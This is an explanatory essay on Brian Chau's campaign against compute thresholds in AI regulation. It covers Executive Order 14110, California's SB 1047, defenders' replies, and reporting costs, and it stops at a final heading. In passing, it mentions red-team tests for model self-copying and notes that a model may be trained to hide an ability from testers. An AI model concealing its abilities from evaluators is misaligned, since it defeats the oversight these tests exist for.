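# Brian Chau's Case Against Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

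## What compute thresholds are and how Brian Chau came to oppose them

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to an AI model once the computing power used to train it passes a stated number. The best-known number, 10^26 operations, appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and, a few months later, in California bill SB 1047. Brian Chau, a writer and former machine learning engineer, campaigned against such rules in 2024 as executive director of Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group in Washington. President Trump has since revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

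### What the number counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of text or other data through it and correcting its errors. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use.

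Training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology that defends thresholds with reservations, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

Lawmakers took an interest in training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. As training compute, data and the number of parameters grow, a model's prediction errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article recommends using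 a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and a rougher one to how much harm it could cause.

A legal threshold, though, is a sharp cutoff, so a rule set at 10^26 operations applies to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 but not to one trained with 9 × 10^25. By the article's count, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP when it was written, up from two in 2017, and no known model had passed 10^26, roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra both exceeded that threshold.

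There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, broad set of data. The EU adds the compute spent on later fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data, so the same model can have different totals under different laws.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its compute rules are in section 4.2, which relies on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. According to the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" means having civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones, and a foundation model is a general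 model that others can adapt to many tasks.

The order set two compute thresholds for models. The general threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because these specialized models need far less compute and might still help someone design a pathogen.

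A company above either line had to tell the government about three things, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training, and the physical and cybersecurity protections around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response

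The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for specific dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied if the machines sat in a single data center, were linked by connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations. It would take longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. The order also told the Commerce Department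 to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines for large training runs.

All of these numbers were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. The order required the Secretary to do this and to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis", but this never happened. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the reporting requirement. Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

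### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill adopted the federal compute threshold but attached much heavier duties to it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, describes an early version of the bill. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", which the bill defined as the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause,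 such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer certified its answer under penalty of perjury and sent it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

A developer who could not rule out the danger had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the finished model. The developer could not start training, or later release the model, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

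Legislators softened the bill over the summer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the final version covered only models that met the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, and to publish and follow a written safety protocol.

Industry associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill from early on. OpenAI also opposed it. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that it would gradually eliminate open-weight frontier models, which are leading models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because their developers would be held responsible for what other people did with them. The legislature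 still passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

Newsom (2024) addressed the threshold in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, describing the key question in the debate as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on an evaluation of "the system's actual risks". Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

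### Reporting and licensing

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. Lawmakers decide separately what the law requires of developers, and much of the dispute over thresholds is about those requirements. A reporting requirement lets developers proceed as long as they tell the government what they are doing, while a licensing regime makes them first get permission, which the government can refuse. Executive Order 14110 imposed a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 required companies to submit information but gave no official the power to stop a training run.

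Licensing had serious backers at the time. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks, which would require developers above a compute threshold to notify the government of their work, have their models evaluated, and obtain a license before release. The draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sorted models into tiers by training compute. Developers in the lower tier would register in advance and run benchmark tests, while those in the upper tier would submit a safety plan and wait for a permit before training or deploying anything. Other proposals went further and would ban training any model above a compute ceiling, except perhaps by an international consortium.

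*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP as the suggested starting thresholds for future, more dangerous systems. Some proposals set the bar much lower. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had called earlier in 2024 for stringent rules on models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and that the consultancy Gladstone AI had suggested making it a felony to release open models far smaller than Meta's Llama 3. Ball is a critic of such proposals, but if his account is right, a 10^23 threshold would have covered a couple of hundred existing models, and opponents had some reason to fear that a high threshold in a first law would later be lowered.

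SB 1047 is harder to classify. It was not strictly a licensing regime, because developers did not need state approval for their models. But the early version barred them from training or releasing a model that carried unreasonable risk, and it left them to judge that risk under threat of perjury and lawsuits. The lack of a licensing requirement might therefore not have reassured them much.

### Chau and Alliance for the Future

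Chau studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, introduced him as tied for the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He worked as a programmer and also wrote about American bureaucracy and political theory for Tablet magazine and for his own newsletter and podcast, From the New World. In an early appearance on Rutt's show, he talked about propaganda and populism. When he returned later, he had started a second newsletter, AI Pluralism, and talked about AI regulation and "nanny rails", a mocking name for the limits that companies put on what their chatbots will say.

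So Chau distrusted regulators before AI became his subject. This distrust is plain in *America's Growth Addiction* (Chau, 2024), an essay he wrote that November after moving to Washington. He divides the country into a "Silicon Road" of founders and engineers and a "Paper Belt" of officials and institutions, and describes the Paper Belt as the people in charge of regulating AI.

Alliance for the Future launched in 2024 with a manifesto that Chau published on From the New World. The group is a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that may lobby without the tight limits placed on charities. Its stated purpose was to oppose "escalating panic" about AI and to speak to lawmakers and the press for "ordinary users, builders, and founders". Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chairs the board, according to the group's *About Us*. The other board members are Jon Askonas, a politics professor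 at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the AI hardware company Extropic and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

In the manifesto, Alliance for the Future opposed "licensing schemes to lock out competitors" and argued that the law should punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone. It also warned that restricting "dual-use" models would cost American lives. The executive order used that term for the models it covered, but it called for reports from their makers and did not restrict the models. Where the manifesto names the order, the objection is about speech. Google had cited the order in a technical paper on its Gemini models, in a passage about choosing outside groups to test them, and Alliance for the Future took this as evidence that government policy was pushing political bias into AI.

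Chau no longer runs the group. Its website lists him among its alumni as "Former Executive Director" but gives no date. He seems to have left after January 2025, since Khan (2025), a podcast host who interviewed him that month, still introduced him as executive director. Reletter's *From the New World*, a directory page for his newsletter, doesn't help date his departure because it gives him the old title beside posts from 2026. In one of those posts, he writes that he spent three months of the past year in America, three in China and six in the Singapore area. It would be hard to run a Washington lobby on that schedule, so he likely left during 2025.

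His recent essays are on other subjects. He wrote one on whether Singapore is boring, prompted by his time at Network School, a residential community for technology workers near the city, and another attacking the legacy of Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who warned of overpopulation. Alliance for the Future has continued without him and has since signed a letter, organized by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asking Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws while it works out national rules.

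## Chau's argument for regulating conduct instead of computing power

Chau bases his case on the view that AI is "a process, not an object", as he put it in the manifesto he published for Alliance for the Future in early 2024. He groups AI with equations, programming languages and speech rather than with oil or shovels. The word covers both simple methods that one engineer could write in a night and the billion-dollar models behind ChatGPT. To regulate all of it, he argues, a government would have to send officials into nearly every company to supervise what software people downloaded and what formulas they wrote down.

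The manifesto's rule is that the law should punish harmful acts. If someone uses the programming language C++ to hack or defraud another person, the law punishes that person, not other C++ programmers or the people who invented the language. Likewise, the police go after an email scammer, not the company that runs the mail server. The manifesto presents this as the approach that has always worked, and as the just one because it punishes culpable individuals instead of groups.

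A compute threshold fails this test because the developer's duties begin when the training run is large enough, before anyone has used the model. The duties are the same for a company whose model will only summarize documents as for one whose model will help a hacker. Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would spare some developers, but those above it would still have duties without having harmed anyone. This is the most robust of Chau's arguments because no change to the number can answer it.

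The argument has weak points, though. The comparison with statistics works well against a law that covers AI in general, but a threshold avoids this problem by covering only a few very large models and exempting the engineer's overnight program. The history is also more mixed than the manifesto suggests. The manifesto cites cars and electricity, but governments license drivers, set crash standards for cars and write wiring codes for houses, all before anyone gets hurt.

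The harder problem is that punishment after the fact works only if society can absorb the harm and the police can catch the culprit. SB 1047 was about mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and Chau argues that language models add little to such dangers. In a February 2025 interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, he told an anecdote about Mark Zuckerberg at a congressional hearing. Lawmakers ask whether Meta's Llama model might give out the recipe for a toxin, and Zuckerberg finds the recipe on Google with his phone. If the information is so dangerous, Chau asked, why hasn't it already led to disaster? His argument is fair for a model that only repeats what a search engine can find, but weaker for one that could coach a novice through the difficult steps or carry out a cyberattack itself. The principle of regulating conduct therefore depends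 on a factual claim about what models can do, and that claim can become less true as they improve.

### Hardware and the compute cap

Chau was friendlier to compute as a regulatory tool than his later campaign suggests. In February 2024, a group of researchers published a paper on governing AI by controlling computing hardware. Chau identified them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. He replied with *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* in From the New World.

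Chau agreed with the paper's main observation that computing power is easier to control than training data or methods. Anyone can order a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models, from Amazon. Getting a lot of them requires a deal with one of two or three major suppliers, which depend in turn on a few manufacturers such as the Taiwanese company TSMC. A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead, but the cloud company still has to get them. Training data mostly comes from the internet, and methods come from published papers or a company's own engineers. To restrict methods, a government would have to threaten people with arrest for publishing research or code, which Chau thought was neither legally nor politically feasible.

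Besides conceding that limits on hardware were practical, Chau wrote that they can "apply fairly to all companies" because total FLOP is an objective measure. He argued that a licensing process or a central agency invites double standards that help established companies and hurt startups. Near the end of the essay, he described a neutral restriction on hardware, "for example through a compute cap", as the best middle ground in theory between effective altruists, accelerationists and his own camp, which he called AI pluralists. A cap would presumably forbid training beyond a certain size, which is stricter than anything in Executive Order 14110. It would also break the manifesto's rule about punishing only harmful acts. Chau seems to have found it tolerable because it would limit physical chips and leave research and publication free.

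He did not expect anyone to get that bargain because of public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own interests. He left the full argument for another article, but the essay contains parts of it. He wrote that effective altruists accept limits on freedom as a means of preventing extinction, while more powerful groups in the same coalition want the limits for their own sake. He had made a similar point in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 200*, saying that most supporters of AI regulation want censorship and that a thoughtful minority gets too much of the attention.

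He also doubted that the researchers would stop at hardware. They had written that any regime for frontier models would include rules on how people deploy AI, and he took this as a sign that they would accept extensive surveillance of engineers. An earlier From the New World post had called the proposals in another paper on regulating frontier models, by 24 authors, totalitarian and a form of regulatory capture. In the February paper, he also objected to a possible government "compute reserve" that would buy up most advanced chips, because he saw no real difference between that and nationalizing the industry.

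His objection to registries applies most directly to the executive order. "If a state demands omniscience into an area it will inevitably demand omnipotence", he wrote, meaning that governments that insist on knowing everything about an activity end up controlling it. On this view, even a pure reporting requirement is dangerous because it is the first step toward licensing. "Inevitably" is too strong, since governments keep registers of companies without running them. But the worry had some basis in 2024, when senators were proposing licenses for models above a compute threshold. The order did not last long enough to test his prediction.

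In this essay, Chau objects to the people who would hold regulatory power, not to counting operations. Someone who trusted the regulator more could accept nearly everything else in the essay and still favor a threshold.

### The campaign against SB 1047

After the California Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, Chau wrote in From the New World that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups". Developers would have to either claim an exemption and risk prosecution for perjury, or do compliance work that he estimated would take months to years. They would also pay fees to fund the new Frontier Model Division. An established company can absorb these costs more easily than a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI.

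Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had said that it would apply only to large, well-resourced developers and not to startups. Chau replied that the compute threshold did not guarantee this, because the bill also covered models with "similar or greater performance" on unspecified benchmarks. A startup that matched the leaders with much less compute would therefore fall under the same rules. This is a good objection to the performance test, but a law with only a compute threshold would not have covered that startup.

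Chau also objected to how the bill treated open-weight models. Its definition of a "derivative model" included unmodified copies and combinations of a model with other software. Chau gave the example of a model that writes a harmless introductory email. If a criminal sends the email with a link to malware, he argued, the model's developer could be liable. Developers of open-weight models, who cannot supervise such combinations, might decide not to publish them. Startups that build on other companies' models would then have fewer to choose from. According to the manifesto, this would matter economically because Meta spent tens of millions of dollars on hardware to train Llama 2, and others could then adapt the model without paying that cost again.

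Chau exaggerated some of this. An ordinary email scam would fall far short of the disasters the bill addressed. He also wrote that the bill would jail developers "who fail to predict how their AI models will be used", but perjury generally requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so an honest misjudgment would not normally be enough. His objection to the burden of making such a prediction under oath was stronger.

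Legislators had removed the criminal penalties by August, when Chau published *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* in From the New World. He admitted this was an improvement but thought the remaining fines could still bankrupt an individual or a small company. Applying the same principle as in the manifesto, he wrote that the main problem was still that the bill punished AI research "instead of bad actors".

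In the same post, Chau quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California representative and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had criticized the bill for using "arbitrary thresholds not backed in science". She also objected that it had little evidence behind it, that it would hurt open-source development, and that catastrophic risks were a federal matter. Chau clearly approved of her criticism. In explaining what he thought she had implied, he wrote about open source, the lack of evidence for extinction risk, and the donors behind the Center for AI Safety. He did not explain why 10^26 in particular was arbitrary, in this post or in the earlier one. The charge of arbitrariness is consistent with his praise for total FLOP as an objective measure, since a cutoff expressed in an objective unit can still be a guess.

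In the August post, Chau also accused the bill's supporters of deception. They had announced the elimination of the Frontier Model Division, but Chau said they had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. This appears to be wrong, because in July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had described a version of the bill that contained both bodies, with a five-person board supervising the division. The amendment removed the division and kept the board, so Chau was right that part of the regulatory structure had survived.

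Chau took the campaign to a wider audience in the libertarian magazine Reason, warning in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* of unintended consequences for the whole country.

### Cheaper compute

In his early-summer post in From the New World, Chau argued that growth in model size would push more and more models past the bill's fixed threshold, making it "a moving target that will affect more companies every year". He named the falling cost of compute as a major factor, because it would let developers train larger models for the same money. If the trend continued, he wrote, the bill would likely apply to at least one model released within the next year and to "a wide range of models in roughly four years", or by about mid-2028.

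This argument is narrower than the version that often circulates. Chau was talking about developers who train ever larger models, and he did not say the law would reach hobbyists or the small models of 2024. He gave no figure for how fast prices were falling. The argument does not come up again in the August post.

In his February 2025 interview with The Jim Rutt Show, Chau discussed costs at length, focusing on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reportedly cut training costs by a factor of at least 20 by changing its methods. Such gains in algorithmic efficiency let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations and so stay further below a compute threshold, unless it uses the saved computation to train a bigger model.

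The version of SB 1047 that Chau described in the early summer had no minimum cost. After legislators added a $100 million minimum, Foley & Lardner called it the key figure because the state could adjust the compute threshold but not the dollar amount. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that only further legislation could change the dollar amount. According to Inside Global Tech, a later text adjusted the amount for inflation and required developers to calculate their costs from average cloud prices at the start of training. Under that rule, a training run of 10^26 operations would no longer be covered if falling compute prices brought its cost below the minimum. Chau's argument therefore applies fully to the executive order, which had no cost test, but much less to the bill as it stood when he wrote in August.

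### The forecast of a slowdown

A year before the fight over SB 1047, Chau had described the future of hardware very differently. In his 2023 essay *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, he argued that the methods behind recent progress had already stagnated or would probably do so within ten years.

The first of these methods was parallel hardware. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, and a suitable chip can do many of these multiplications at the same time because they don't depend on each other. Ordinary processors can do only a few at once. Researchers got a large gain in speed by moving to graphics processors, and another from chips designed for machine learning, such as Google's TPUs. Chau argued that after that, further speed would come mostly from using more chips, which cost more money and lose time and electricity passing data to one another.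 He cited estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold because a model ten times larger also needs roughly ten times as much data.

His second example was low-level code. Programmers write in languages such as Python, and other programs translate their work into instructions for the chip, often wastefully. Engineers can avoid much of this waste by writing kernels, short pieces of code tuned to one operation on one kind of chip. Chau compared the untuned process to a nuclear power plant that runs an enormous flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public with electricity. Removing the flashlight saves a great deal of energy, but only once. After that, a brilliant engineer's kernel is only slightly faster than a competent one's.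 Tuned kernels also make it harder to try new designs, because a new operation has no tuned code at first and runs slowly.

He concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and he put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 5 percent. His definition, roughly that of the funder Open Philanthropy, was an AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. He drew the political lesson that progress is fragile and that overregulation, "particularly restriction on access rather than development", could end it. In *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, a March 2024 podcast episode by the political writer Hanania (2024), he discussed the danger that regulation would halt AI as it had halted nuclear power. Compute thresholds mostly concern development, so by the essay's ranking they are a lesser danger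 than rules about who may use a model. A law that requires a license before release would restrict both development and access.

The forecast has done badly. Chau also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader replied that there was no strong evidence of barriers in hardware, kernels or parallelization, and that AI programming assistants might soon speed up the writing of kernels. The reader's doubts have held up much better than the essay. AI progress has accelerated since 2023, and by September 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, was saying it had "gone into overdrive". Chau was right that larger training runs would become very expensive. His 5 percent estimate runs until 2043, but the slowdown he based it on has not come.

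The essay also fits poorly with his later worry about cheaper compute. In 2023 Chau wrote that newer chips were "somewhat less efficient per dollar" than older ones. If that had remained true, buying them would have brought a developer with a fixed budget no closer to 10^26 operations. In 2024 he expected the same developer to train larger models every few years. A developer whose current model took 2.5 × 10^25 operations could reach the threshold without spending more once the number of operations per dollar had doubled twice. That would take four years if it doubled every two years, and eight if it doubled every four.

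The two positions are partly compatible. Prices can fall more slowly without ceasing to fall, older chips get cheaper as new ones come out, and budgets can grow even when prices don't fall. Chau called cheaper compute a major factor in the growth of models, not the only one. But if hardware had stalled as he predicted, few developers would have crossed the threshold, and the moving target would have moved slowly. Fast growth makes his warning about the threshold more plausible, but it undercuts his assurance that AI would stay close to its 2023 abilities, which was one reason for thinking that the law could safely wait until someone committed a crime.

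## Whether a compute line is arbitrary and whom it favours

No prominent defender of compute thresholds seems to have answered Chau by name, but some replied to other critics who made similar arguments. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler disagreed with the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who had called fixed thresholds "shortsighted" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published a response to Newsom's veto message, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a few weeks after the message came out. The economist Samuel Hammond rejected the charge of regulatory capture in 2024 without saying who had made it.

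In their replies on arbitrariness, the defenders are really answering Hooker and Lofgren, whose complaint Chau only quoted. Chau himself feared that thresholds entrench incumbents, so the replies on that point address him more directly.

### Why defenders chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chau reviewed in February 2024, contains the basic case for governing compute. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the three to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

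A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Reaching 10^26 operations in three months would take about 40,000 of them, and more in practice. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas nobody can easily take back a published method or data set. It is quantifiable because anyone with the records can count operations, provided they agree on how to count. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, two companies could report totals for the same run that differed by a factor of two.

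Chau accepted most of this. Sastry and colleagues also listed dangers he would recognize, including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

Heim and Koessler added that training compute suits a legal definition because it correlates with capability and a developer can estimate it before training begins. They conceded that direct measures of capability or risk would be better proxies for danger, but thought them too hard to obtain early enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why testing is difficult. Testers can examine a model only once it exists, and there is no standard set of tests. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or badly because its developer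 trained it to hide an ability. Even if testers find no dangerous skill, they can hardly prove that the model lacks one.

### The filter and the speed limit

The defenders want the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and do not claim that a model above 10^26 operations is dangerous. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a company whose model crosses the line notifies the government and tests the model, and the results largely determine what precautions it must take. Regulators could impose some precautions as soon as a model crosses the line, but should be able to lift them if the model turns out to be safe. Transformer described a similar two-stage system and added that regulators could raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved harmless.

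This is a good answer to the objection that compute measures danger badly, since a first filter can be crude. It fits Executive Order 14110, which called for reports and test results, close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. It fits the early version of SB 1047 less well, because that bill required developers to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury before training them, a heavy requirement to base on a crude measure. It also doesn't address Chau's objection to duties that begin before any harm.

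Another question is why the line should be at 10^26 and not somewhere else. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a working group for advice on frontier models. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, commented on the group's draft. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) conceded that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, just as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour could be 66; governments set such limits anyway.

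The comparison answers the complaint that two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of the line, but it is a weaker answer to Lofgren's complaint about evidence. Traffic engineers have long records of crashes at different speeds, but nobody had comparable records for AI models when the Biden administration chose 10^26. That number was just above the compute used for existing models, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This made it a sensible place to start looking for new dangers, but not evidence of where danger begins. Heim and Koessler acknowledged high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, points out that neither side explained its choice. Lofgren was right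 that the number lacked evidence, even if she was wrong to infer that a threshold has no use.

### More capability from less training compute

A compute threshold works as a filter only if the most capable models are generally also the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer wrote in late 2024 that this had consistently been true of leading language models. Evidence from the following two years supports it less clearly.

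Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the relationship with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's estimated capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, then tracked how b changed over time. When b rises, a model needs less compute to reach the same capability.

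Estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of roughly two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. At three times a year, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At 60 times a year, the requirement would fall below that level within one year.

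Small developers may benefit less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Both help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, a laboratory with a modest budget gains less from new methods than the headline figures imply, and dangerous models are less likely to come from obscure developers. The risk from a rich company that stays just below the line would remain.

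By 2025 the leading companies were doing roughly that, for commercial reasons. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Yet GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, in which a model that has already learned from its main body of data practices reasoning through problems. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that such methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

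In the same analysis, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The executive order's general threshold of 10^26 is about five times GPT-4's compute, so those models would have fallen below it. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later stages used so little compute, but that advice is now outdated.

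Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training compute, so its own compute total understates what it can do. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers models distilled from those above its threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does not mention distillation.

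A developer or user can use more compute when running a finished model, for instance by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on compute used this way, though it still describes thresholds as a useful first screen. Weil and colleagues partly defend thresholds on the grounds that when two models get the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. Training compute thus still correlates with performance, but less closely than it did in 2023.

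### Missed models and burdened ones

All of these findings concern dangerous models that a threshold might miss. Chau complained instead that the law would burden people whose models were harmless. Critics often make both complaints at once, as when Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that compute rules will always be both over- and under-inclusive. That is true, but the two faults call for opposite remedies. If efficient training lets dangerous models fall below the line, the natural response is to lower it or add other tests, and *The Closing Window* concludes that the threshold would have to come down. This evidence does not support Chau's conclusion that the government should leave model developers alone.

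Replacing the compute line with a performance test would make matters worse from Chau's point of view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, and defines frontier AI as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. SB 1047's early performance test was similar, and Chau attacked it for its effect on startups.

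Some dangerous models would escape either kind of rule. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Specialized programs like this need little compute and would do poorly on general benchmarks.

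There is less evidence that compute thresholds catch harmless models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of the leading models without clearly outperforming them, so a threshold can subject a model to scrutiny that its abilities don't warrant. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the scrutiny is.

### What reporting would have cost

As Chau argued, fixed costs hurt small firms more. If a law costs every company it covers $1 million, that is 10 percent of a $10 million training budget but only 1 percent of a $100 million one. A compute threshold, however, exempts the firms for which the percentage would be highest. Hammond made this reply in 2024, arguing that safety tests and disclosures for training runs of $100 million or more were no meaningful barrier to entry, given what the compute itself costs. He supported oversight of the few leading laboratories even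 though he considered most proposed AI rules ill-conceived or premature and wanted extensive deregulation in other parts of the economy.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to email it every quarter about large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, according to the Federal Register (2024). It estimated that the work would take these companies a combined 5,000 hours a year.

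Split among 15 companies, the 5,000 hours come to about 333 each, or two months of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, each company would spend about $167,000, less than 0.2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. If only five companies shared the hours, each would still spend just 0.5 percent.

The department had a reason to keep its estimate low, because finding a significant effect on many small firms would have required it to prepare a further analysis. It also expected the number of companies to grow. Trump revoked the order before the rule was final, so no one can compare the estimate with actual costs. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before reporting became a serious obstacle to a company that can afford such a run, so Hammond's argument is stronger on reporting.

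### Licensing and liability

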